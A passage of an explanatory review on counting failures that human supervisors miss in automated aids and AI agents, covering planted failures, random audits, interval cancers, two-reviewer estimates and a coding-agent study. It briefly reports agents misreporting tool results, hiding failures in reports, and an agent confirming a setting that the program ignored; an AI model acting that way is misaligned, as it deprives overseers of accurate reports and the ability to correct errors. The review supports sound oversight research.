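A user who misses 22% of failures in the long run would still catch 12 in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 failures with no misses.

Waiting for that many failures is rarely practical. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases and its user handles 50 cases a day, 12 failures take 240 working days, or about a year. Narrowing the interval around 33% to ten points on either side requires about 85 failures, which would take seven years, and few aids stay the same for that long. Collecting the 300 failures would take 25 years.

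The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they are calculated as if each miss were independent. If a person misses three failures in a row while absorbed in another task, all three misses come from one lapse. Evaluators can collect data faster by planting failures, even in real work, but the user then encounters more failures than the aid would normally produce.

### One failure per person

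Researchers can keep failures rare and still get a count by testing many people and making the aid fail once for each. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, did this with the same three tasks as the gauge experiment. One group did all three tasks and another only monitored the gauges. A third group did a simple vigilance task, watching a display for an occasional signal.

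About half of the people with three tasks missed the aid's only failure. They did worse than people who monitored engine malfunctions by hand, so poor monitoring doesn't require a long series of failures. They were also more likely to catch the failure in the first ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the last ten. People with the simple vigilance task declined too, apparently without any automation to trust, so the decline doesn't necessarily show growing complacency. People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late.

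De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, tested drivers with a single emergency in a driving simulator. Twenty people rode in an automated car, sometimes at the head of a line of cars and sometimes only a second or a quarter of a second behind the car in front. When the automated system failed, only half of them took over control of the speed, which they had to do to avoid getting uncomfortably close to the next car.

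De Waard and colleagues took this to support the idea that automated driving is susceptible to complacency. However, the drivers rated the emergency the riskiest part of the experiment, which suggests many had noticed something wrong. Some of those who did nothing may have expected the system to recover. Others may have been unsure what distance was too close, since at 100 km/h a quarter of a second is only about seven metres.

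A study with one failure per person can estimate the group's miss rate, but not how often each person would miss a failure, because an individual score can only be 0 or 100%. If 12 of 24 people miss the failure, the 95% interval for the group's rate runs from about 31% to 69%. All 24 might have had an even chance of catching it, or 12 might always catch such a failure and the other 12 never would. An employer might redesign the display in the first case and retrain those 12 people in the second.

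A second failure would help tell these possibilities apart. If everyone had an even chance of missing each failure, about a quarter of the group would miss both. If instead one type of person always missed failures and the other never did, half would miss both. But by the second failure, those who noticed the first would know that the aid can fail.

Comparing groups takes a lot of people. A researcher would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a miss rate of 50% with the aid and 25% without it.

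Even with many participants, the result depends on which failure the researcher chose. In three experiments with versions of the same space-capsule simulation, researchers gave each participant one wrong diagnosis and counted how many followed it.

| Experiment | People who followed the wrong diagnosis | Commission rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | 5 of 24 | 21% | 9% to 40% |
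| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 43% | 29% to 58% |
| Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey | 17 of 23 | 74% | 54% to 87% |

The intervals for 21% and 74% don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to come from chance differences between small groups of students. The experiments differed in training, in the version of the simulation, and possibly in how hard it was to disprove the faulty diagnosis. The intervals include the uncertainty from testing only a few people, but not the uncertainty from testing them on only one failure.

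### Is the first failure special?

Before an aid first fails, its user may have been told that it can fail but has never seen it happen. Many researchers therefore expect people to handle the first failure worse than later ones, and they call this the first-failure effect. Because of this expected effect, Wickens and colleagues compared missing advice with wrong advice at the first failure.

The clearest example comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 engineering students to run the space capsule's life-support system and warned all of them that the aid could fail. During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it failed to announce two of the ten, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about these failures.

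The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, stayed silent at the tenth, handled the next two correctly, stayed silent at the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. A silent failure counted as missed if the student had not clicked to confirm a fault before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range.

At the first silent failure, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The drop from 80% to 22% is less likely to be due to the second fault being easier, because the trained group missed both faults at the same rate.

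These percentages come from very few people. They imply about eight of ten students in the warned group at the first failure and two of nine at the second, and two of 11 in the trained group at each failure. For the warned group, the interval around the 80% runs from 49% to 94%, and the interval around the 22% runs from 6% to 55%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but its size is very uncertain.

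If the two rates were accurate, the measured miss rate would depend largely on the number of planted failures. A person who misses the first failure 80% of the time and later ones 22% of the time would average a 27% miss rate over 12 failures. In a job where the aid fails once in several years, the actual miss rate might be closer to 80%.

Other experiments don't show the same pattern. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, every student caught the first failure and all the misses came at the second. Prinzel describes the students with the aid as slower to respond to the first failure and faster at the second, but they sped up by only about two seconds. The gap between the groups closed mainly because the students without the aid slowed down by almost ten seconds. In the gauge experiment, people with a constant aid did no worse than the others in the first ten minutes, when they met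 their first failures, but fell behind afterwards.

Some of the disagreement may depend on whether people find out about the failures they miss. In the gauge experiment, a pointer that nobody corrected went back to normal after ten seconds, so a participant who missed the first failure didn't know about it when the second came. In the space capsule experiment, an unrepaired fault pushed the readings out of range, so most students who didn't catch it in time probably noticed it eventually and could be more careful next time.

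The extra care may not last, as it didn't for the drivers whose automated car swerved. The second silent failure in the space capsule came only about 20 minutes after the first, so the 22% doesn't show how the same students would have done six months later. After a long enough period without failures, a user might respond to the next one much as they did to the first.

### How planted failures change the user

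The students who had met silent failures in training opened more readings in the test, even before the aid failed. In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the display showed nothing wrong, they opened an average of 19.1 readings per minute, compared with 14.4 in the group that had only been warned. An experimenter who plants failures to measure how closely people watch an aid therefore also teaches them to watch it more closely. Manzey and colleagues likewise found that failures affected people more than experience of the aid working well.

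People's learning was specific to the kind of failure they met in training. Students trained with silent failures did not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. On average, students opened 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, with no significant difference between the groups. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of all students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, people who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system more when the aid was silent.

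Bahner and colleagues conclude that omission and commission errors are independent, and that training should include failures of every function people will rely on. Finding no link between the errors is weak evidence for independence, because a study with groups of 11 or 12 could miss a fairly large link. But the pattern makes sense, because opening readings while the aid is silent and checking a diagnosis once it appears are different habits, and a failure in training gave people a reason to change only one of them.

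The order of failures affects the miss rate. A planted silent failure will probably lower the miss rate for later silent failures, but may leave responses to wrong advice largely unchanged. If the count includes both kinds of failure, the combined miss rate could fall even though people follow wrong advice as readily as before.

Individual misses were less closely related to checking than the group averages suggest. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between the students who caught the first silent failure and those who missed it, but with only about 20 students facing one silent failure, a real link could easily have gone undetected. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had clearly checked more, opening 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. A student who opens many readings can still miss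 a failure by looking at the wrong one at the wrong moment.

### Do people miss rare events without automation?

People are bad at watching for something that seldom happens, with or without an aid. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which people with no aid to trust detected a signal more often the more probable it was. They had to respond to most items and hold back on a few, which may make rare signals especially hard to catch because the long run of ordinary items builds up a habit of responding.

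People working by hand have to catch every malfunction, while people with an aid only have to catch the ones it misses. The complacency effect therefore combines the effect of having an aid with the effect of having fewer events to catch.

To separate these effects, a researcher could add a group that works by hand and meets only the malfunctions that the aid would have missed. If A is the detection rate of people who work by hand and meet every malfunction, B is the rate in this added group, and C is the rate with the aid, then:

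complacency effect = A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Suppose people working without an automated aid catch 75% of problems when problems are common and 55% when they are rare. With the aid, they catch 33% of equally rare problems that the aid misses. Comparing the first rate with the last gives a complacency effect of 42 points, but 20 of those points come from rarity and only 22 from having the aid.

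Someone deciding whether to install an aid should use the full 42 points, because the aid will make these events rarer in practice. A researcher who wants to know whether people watch less because they have an aid should use the 22 points.

Several well-known experiments compared people who had very different numbers of events to catch.

| Experiment | Events to catch without the aid | Events to catch with the aid |
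|---|---|---|
| Gauges, better constant aid | 16 every ten minutes | 2 every ten minutes |
| Radar | 24 in two hours | 2 in two hours |
| Skitka's simulated flights | 100 in just over an hour | 6 silent failures in the same time |

Gouraud and colleagues put the manual detection rate in the gauge experiment at over 70%. Compared with the constant group's average of 33%, that gives a complacency effect of at least 37 percentage points. Rarity may explain some of this effect but is unlikely to explain most of it, because people did about equally badly with seven failures every ten minutes as with two. For the same reason, rarity probably doesn't undermine the main finding of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the advantage of a variable aid over a constant one, though it may have inflated the measured drop from manual performance.

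The radar students with the aid had only two events to catch in two hours, yet they did almost as well as those without it. Rarity should have widened the gap between the groups, which makes the small difference more striking. In Skitka's experiment, the students without the aid missed only 3% of the six events, but they were also responding to another event about every 40 seconds. How they would have done with only those six events is unknown, so some of the 38-point effect may be due to rarity.

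This problem affects the mammogram study less. Readers with the aid still had to examine every image and decide whether it showed cancer, so the aid didn't reduce the number of cancers they had to find. Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment is more affected, because the people with the aid had one failure to catch, while those working by hand apparently had several malfunctions. The group with the simple vigilance task shows that people can miss rare signals without automation, but it can't serve as the missing baseline because its members watched a different display and had no other tasks.

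Another way to deal with rarity is to keep the number of failures the same and change only what people expect. Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, using an air traffic control simulation in which the aid failed to deal with one conflict between aircraft. They told some participants to expect high reliability at that point and others to expect low reliability. Those who expected low reliability trusted the aid less and were better at detecting the failure. Because the aid failed once for both groups, how often people met failures can't explain the difference. Those who expected low reliability may have watched more closely or been more ready to step in, and counting false interventions would help to show which.

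## How can failures that nobody noticed be counted in real work?

At work, nobody has an experimenter's list of when the aid failed. People usually learn of a failure because the user caught it, which means it wasn't a miss. To count misses, an employer therefore has to look for errors among outputs that everyone accepted.

### What ordinary records leave out

Software logs usually show when a user rejected or changed an aid's output. The number of these overrides depends on two things that the log doesn't show, how often the aid failed and how often the user noticed:

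overrides = automation failures × detection rate + correct outputs wrongly rejected

Suppose two people each handle 1,000 outputs from an automated aid and rightly override 20. If the first person's aid was wrong 20 times and the second's was wrong 100 times, the first person caught every failure and the second missed 80. Both logs show 20 overrides, so a low override count can mean a good aid or a careless user.

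Trends in a log are also ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on supervising AI agents, suggest tracking whether users disagree with an agent less over time and whether they spend less time on each review while approving as much as before. Less disagreement might mean that users have begun to approve everything, but disagreement would also fall if the agent got better. Shorter reviews are a reasonable warning sign, though the students in the space-capsule simulation also opened fewer readings as they learned which ones mattered. An employer can use both trends to decide where to look for missed failures, but not to count them.

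Asking users doesn't provide this count, because they can report only the failures they noticed. Some may suspect that they are missing failures, but they can't say how many.

Accident reports record only the missed failures that ended in harm. If one missed failure in 500 led to an accident, a year with 500 missed failures would have a 37% chance of passing without any accident, and the employer might conclude that users were catching everything. In practice, nobody knows what fraction of missed failures lead to accidents. Accident reports also leave out the failures that users caught, so the miss rate among the reported failures is close to 100% however careful the users are.

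### Planting failures in real work

Many airports use a system called threat image projection to test screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of bags. Real guns and bombs rarely turn up, so the system inserts a pre-recorded image of one into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It records a hit if the screener reports the threat in time and a miss otherwise, and it tells the screener the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites figures of about 80% to 90% from earlier studies. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they can go back to work.

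The 88% is closer to a manual baseline than to a detection rate for automation failures, because screeners using a conventional X-ray machine search the image without an aid. Chavaillaz and colleagues note that some newer machines mark possible explosives. To count missed failures on those machines, an airport would have to plant explosives that the machine leaves unmarked and calculate a separate hit rate for them. Planted explosives that the machine marks would raise the overall hit rate without showing whether screeners catch the ones it leaves unmarked.

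Planted threats also have to look real. Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that some did not, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Fifty-one screeners then rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% contained a visible fault or an implausible scene. The share was 65% when the system had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

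These faults probably make the hit rate too high. A screener who recognises a badly inserted image is credited with a detection without having found the threat as they would find a real one. In images of bags, the faults were also more common when the bag was uncluttered and the threat was in plain view, which makes the threat easy to find anyway. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners might start looking for the faults instead of for weapons. Planting threats also makes them more common, which changes how people search, so the hit rate may not reflect how well the same screeners would do without the planted images.

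Even so, scores on planted images seem to reflect real skill. Researchers analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reasonably reliable score, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. If a screener catches 88 of 100, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 80% to 93%, which is narrow enough to identify a struggling screener but not to rank average ones.

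Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with AI agents, by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the person supervising it notices. An employer could respond to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues call these misses direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a fresh and attentive person might miss the same error. To decide whether a miss warrants retraining, the employer would need to know how often fresh, attentive people catch that error.

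The result also depends heavily on which errors the employer plants. Participants in the emissions trial by Beck and colleagues caught garbled figures far more often than errors that required knowledge of the accounting rules. An employer who planted only garbled figures would get a misleadingly high detection rate, and would learn nothing about kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Planting errors is safer in some jobs than in others. A planted gun exists only on the screen, but a wrong dose planted in a hospital's prescribing software could reach a patient unless something else stopped it.

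Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge two more drawbacks of monitoring people this way. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers may use the data to judge staff instead of supporting them. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. For example, screeners might hunt for badly inserted images.

### Auditing accepted outputs at random

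An employer can avoid planting anything by drawing a random sample of the outputs that users accepted and having someone establish the correct answer for each. Suppose that users of an aid flag 100 failures and accept 10,000 outputs. An auditor checks 400 of the accepted outputs, chosen at random, and finds 8 wrong. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests that about 2% of all the accepted outputs are wrong:

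missed failures ≈ 10,000 × 8/400 = 200

detection rate ≈ 100 / (100 + 200) = 33%

The log alone contained 100 caught failures and no sign of the other 200.

An estimate based on only eight errors is imprecise. Wilson's method gives a 95% interval for the error rate of about 1.0% to 3.9%, or between 102 and 390 missed failures, so the detection rate could be roughly 20% to 50%. If the auditor checked four times as many outputs and again found 2% wrong, the range for the detection rate would narrow to between 26% and 41%. An audit of 400 outputs that found no errors would still be compatible with about 75 missed failures.

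Auditing only outputs that look suspicious, such as those a user approved within seconds, is likely to find more errors per check, but it can bias the estimate of missed failures in either direction. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted outputs look suspicious and 110 of those are wrong, while the other 9,000 contain 90 errors. An auditor who checks 400 suspicious outputs will find about 44 errors, or 11%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 outputs gives 1,100 missed failures instead of 200, and a detection rate of 8%. Applying it only to the 1,000 suspicious outputs gives 110 missed failures and a detection rate of 48%.

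The auditor can still concentrate on suspicious outputs, as long as the audit includes a random sample of the others and weights each group by its size. If 200 outputs from each group yield 22 errors and 2 errors, the estimate is:

missed failures ≈ 1,000 × 22/200 + 9,000 × 2/200 = 110 + 90 = 200

Almost half of this total now depends on two errors in the ordinary group, so the auditor shouldn't make that sample too small.

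Auditors make mistakes too. If the auditor in the original example noticed only 80% of errors, the 8 errors found would mean the sample contained about 10, and the true number of missed failures would be about 250. False alarms can distort the estimate more, because nearly all of the sample is correct. If the auditor wrongly marked 1% of correct outputs as errors, that would add about 4 false errors to the 8 real ones and raise the estimate from 200 to 300. The employer should have someone confirm each error the auditor finds, and also check the users' 100 flags, some of which may be false interventions.

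Auditors may also find errors that the user could not have caught, so they need to record what information the user had at the time. An error that shows up only in a document the user never received should count toward the aid's failures but not toward the user's miss rate.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Some errors become known without an audit. A woman whose mammogram looked clear may find a lump a year later. Doctors use the term "interval cancer" for a cancer diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Many researchers use the number of interval cancers to judge how much screening misses.

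Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared interval cancer rates in a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. For half of the women, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them look for cancer. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval was 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or increased them by as much as 18%. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which was the researchers' aim.

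They also report that screening with AI had higher sensitivity, finding 80.5% of cancers compared with 73.8% without it. Sensitivity here is:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The gain in sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the 1.4 extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. If some of the extra cancers were growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, this method would not have counted them as misses had they gone undetected. Finding them would still have raised the sensitivity figure, and may have helped the women.

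Many interval cancers aren't misses, because some tumours grow after the screening and others don't show on an X-ray. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%.

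Reviewers cannot always tell whether a failure was missed or was impossible to see. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged that 8 of 46 interval cancers had been clearly missed. Another 10 had shown slight but significant signs, 9 had shown slight signs that were not specific to cancer, and 19 had shown nothing. The share missed is 17% if only the clear cases count and 39% if those with significant signs count too. The radiologists also had information about the cancers during the review, and a faint shadow is much easier to see once you know a tumour grew there. A fairer review would mix these mammograms with those of healthy women and not tell the radiologists which were which.

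An evaluator can't tell whether an interval cancer involved an automation failure without also knowing what the aid reported at the time. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at mammograms from Norway and found that two versions of an AI system gave about 45% of interval cancers their highest risk score. A radiologist who had seen such a score and cleared the woman anyway would have dismissed a correct warning, not missed an automation failure.

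An AI system may give a high score but mark the wrong place. In the review of 46 interval cancers, one system marked the right place in 35% of cases and the wrong place in another 24%. If a screening programme kept only the scores, an evaluator might credit the system with detecting cancers when it had marked healthy tissue. The programme would have to store the marks as the radiologist saw them, because a newer version of the software might put them elsewhere.

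Waiting for missed failures to come to light can also take years. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. By the time an employer has such results, the aid may have changed.

In many jobs, only some decisions can be checked against later outcomes. A bank that uses software to assess loan applications eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay, but it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so mistaken rejections go unrecorded.

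### Comparing two independent reviewers

When there is no later outcome to check against and no certain way to establish the right answer, two reviewers can each search the same outputs for errors without seeing what the other finds. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark the fish in one catch and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

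Suppose that the first reviewer finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, and that 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, the 24 they found must be 60% of the total, so the total is 40. As a formula, with n1 and n2 for the numbers each reviewer found and m for the number they both found:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

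Together, the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, which leaves about four of the estimated 40 that neither found. With numbers this small, chance alone could make that estimate wrong by about five.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Real reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and overlook the same subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose that the outputs also contained 20 errors that only a tax lawyer would recognise, and neither reviewer was a tax lawyer. They would still find 30 and 24 errors, with 18 in common, so the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60 and they would have missed 24. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

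The estimate is invalid if the reviewers discuss their findings with each other. If the second reviewer looked at the first one's list and the overlap rose from 18 to 23, the formula would give a total of about 31 errors. The two would have found 31 different errors between them, so they would seem to have missed none.

A reviewer who sees the aid's output isn't independent either, even if they never meet the other reviewer. Both may accept the same plausible wrong answer, or skip the same part of an image because the aid didn't mark it, as some readers may have done in the 2004 mammogram study. In Skitka's experiment, adding a second crew member who saw the same aid did not reduce either kind of error. At least one reviewer should therefore work through the case from the beginning without seeing the aid's output. This takes more work than glancing over a finished answer, which is probably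 why many organisations have the second reviewer do only that.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. If the system's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The system could therefore draw attention to cancers that both radiologists had missed, without influencing their first readings.

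The same paper cites figures from the German screening programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram and the programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Comparing the two radiologists' lists would not have revealed all the missed cancers, because a cancer that doesn't show on the image can't be on either list. It can be counted only after a later diagnosis.

An employer can also treat the user as one of the two reviewers. Suppose an independent reviewer works through a random sample of cases without the aid and finds 24 of the aid's errors, 18 of which the user had flagged. The user's estimated detection rate is 18/24, or 75%. This estimate is probably too high, because the errors the reviewer missed are likely to be harder than average for the user too.

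### Coding the record afterwards

Evaluators can also review the work and note who made each error and who caught it, but they need a full record for this, not just the finished product. According to Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, Ziming Luo and co-workers found that failures in automated AI research were often hard to detect from the final paper alone, and that auditors did much better with the code and a full record of the system's steps.

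In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to their own experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that scanned samples of tiny crystals with a powerful X-ray beam. A lead agent passed the scientist's requests to four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced plots. The work took more than 50 hours over three sessions, and the researchers kept every message sent by the scientist or the agents.

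A language model then read the messages and picked out the corrections, meaning occasions when someone showed that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, it identified who had introduced the error and who had fixed it. Two separate passes looked for corrections, and a correction found by only one pass counted only if at least two of three further checks confirmed it.

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
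|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that someone corrected | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Introduced by an agent | 77 | 137 | 121 |
| Agents' errors that the scientist caught | 15 (19%) | 12 (9%) | 26 (21%) |
| All errors caught by whoever introduced them | 34 (39%) | 41 (25%) | 54 (38%) |

(For the remaining 5, 16 and 15 errors, the model found no message that introduced them.)

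Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist often noticed that a plot made no physical sense.

The percentages in the fourth row aren't detection rates, because Luthra and colleagues credit each correction to whoever caught the error first. If an agent caught an error within seconds, the scientist had no chance to catch it, so the other 79% to 91% of the agents' errors are not the scientist's misses. Crediting only the first catch also rules out the two-reviewer estimate, because the record doesn't show which errors a second participant would have found independently.

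The number of corrections also can't show which session went best. There were about 6 corrections per 100 messages in the first session and 9 in each of the others. As with a count of overrides, the higher number could mean that the agents made more errors in the later sessions, when the analysis was more demanding, or that the team caught more of them.

The coding started from corrections, so its biggest gap is errors that nobody ever discovered. One error in the third session nearly went undiscovered. The scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. It was, but the program ignored it and kept measuring on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist happened to notice the spacing in a plot, and an agent fixed the program. Had the scientist not noticed, the transcript would have contained only the agent's confirmation, and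 a coder would have had no reason to doubt it.

The coding could also have missed errors that somebody noticed. The scientist could have spotted a mistake and left it uncorrected, or corrected it by typing a command directly into the instrument's controls, which remained available throughout. An agent may have corrected its own mistake before sending a message. Someone may also find a mistake in the data months after the transcript ended.

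Luthra and colleagues checked the coding by having two models from another company judge all 392 corrections. One model's judgments matched the full account of who had introduced, caught and fixed the error in 84% of cases, and the other's in 79%. A human annotator agreed in 18 of 21 cases. These checks can reveal corrections that the first model misread, but not errors that were never corrected. The researchers state that their checks are "not a validation against a ground truth" and caution that the results come from one scientist at one instrument.

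The agents may also have tended to miss the same errors, because all of them ran mainly on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. One agent checking another's work is probably less independent than a second person with different training would be. Agents with different roles did catch many of each other's errors, but they could all have missed an error that the model tends to overlook.

A random audit could estimate how many failures the coding missed. The transcripts contain 1,220 findings, which are results that a participant reported as established. An expert who had not taken part could draw a random sample of the findings that nobody had challenged and check each one against the raw measurements. Checking against the agents' plots would not be enough, because an error in the analysis would appear there too. If 6 of 200 sampled findings turned out to be wrong, about 3% of the unchallenged findings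 would be unrecorded failures.

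## How are missed failures counted when an AI agent does the whole task?

Unlike a decision aid, an AI agent plans a task, carries it out and returns a finished result, such as a computer program or a filled shopping basket. The user often doesn't watch the steps and only decides whether to accept the result. A missed failure is then an error that is still in the result when the user accepts it.

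### One task can contain many failures

An agent's errors are harder to separate than the malfunctions in the gauge experiment. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to complete a task and has a 1% chance of making an error at each. About 40% of its tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and some will contain several. If a task contains three errors and the user has a 70% chance of catching each, the user will catch all three only 34% of the time. The miss rate is 30% if the evaluator counts errors, but 66% if they count tasks with at least one missed error.

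One error can also cause others. Suppose an agent uses the wrong exchange rate at the start of an expenses report, which makes 12 totals wrong. The user notices one wrong total and tells the agent, which corrects the rate and all 12 totals. The user noticed only one of the 12 wrong totals, but that was enough to get the error behind all of them corrected. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent that builds web applications wrote a login check with reversed logic, which let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. An evaluator could count this as one missed failure or as more than 170.

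Unlike the people watching the gauges, an agent's user may also have nothing to check the result against except the agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes misreport what their tools returned or write reports that hide failures. Asking the agent to check its own work may be little better than the hourly position plots on the *Royal Majesty*, which used the same GPS as the autopilot.

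### Defects that passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made missed failures easier to count by planting one known defect in each faulty program. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automated checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem.

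Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work, but the researchers told them these covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent wrote a program to calculate how much each member of a business owed. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could have found this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero.

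Participants readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, a detection rate of 39% and a miss rate of 61%. Detection depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes into one. Detection also seemed to rise with skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

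After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The detection rate then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the increase, but one participant said that learning of a failure had made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. The 28% rate is probably the better guide to how people behave when nobody has shown them what they missed.

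A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### At what stage is a failure missed?

Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace how far each person got with each silent defect.

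| How far the participant got | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as missed unless the participant fixed it. This gives 43 misses (61%) and measures how often the finished work was still wrong. Counting only defects that participants didn't notice would give 39 misses (55%). Counting only people who did nothing beyond the required checks would give six (8%), which measures how often people made no visible effort to check the work.

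A rule requiring one extra check would have made little difference, because participants already made an extra check in 65 of the 71 cases. Many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. Some participants asked the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. The five who had evidence of the defect in front of them resemble the students in the space-capsule simulation who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

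Participants also improved between rounds in a way that the rate of checking did not show. They made extra checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They had become better at choosing tests and understanding the results.

### Confidence, time and eye movements

In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was only slightly higher when people fixed the defect.

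Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, on the task where they fixed the defect. However, they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

Participants also spent longer on tasks in which they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent fixing the code. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Constant typing would therefore often have been a misleading sign of careful checking.

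Eye movements recorded with smart glasses did not reliably show who would catch a defect. Across all participants, people's eyes paused less often when they fixed the defect (147 times per minute) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, eyes paused about seven more times per minute in the task where they succeeded. The overall difference may therefore reflect differences between people rather than how closely they were checking. Heart and breathing measurements did not separate successes from misses either.

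Eye-tracking can still be useful despite these results. The measures described how people's eyes moved, not whether they had read the faulty line. In the 2005 study of air traffic controllers, the useful measure was how often they looked at a particular display.

### When users change their idea of a correct result

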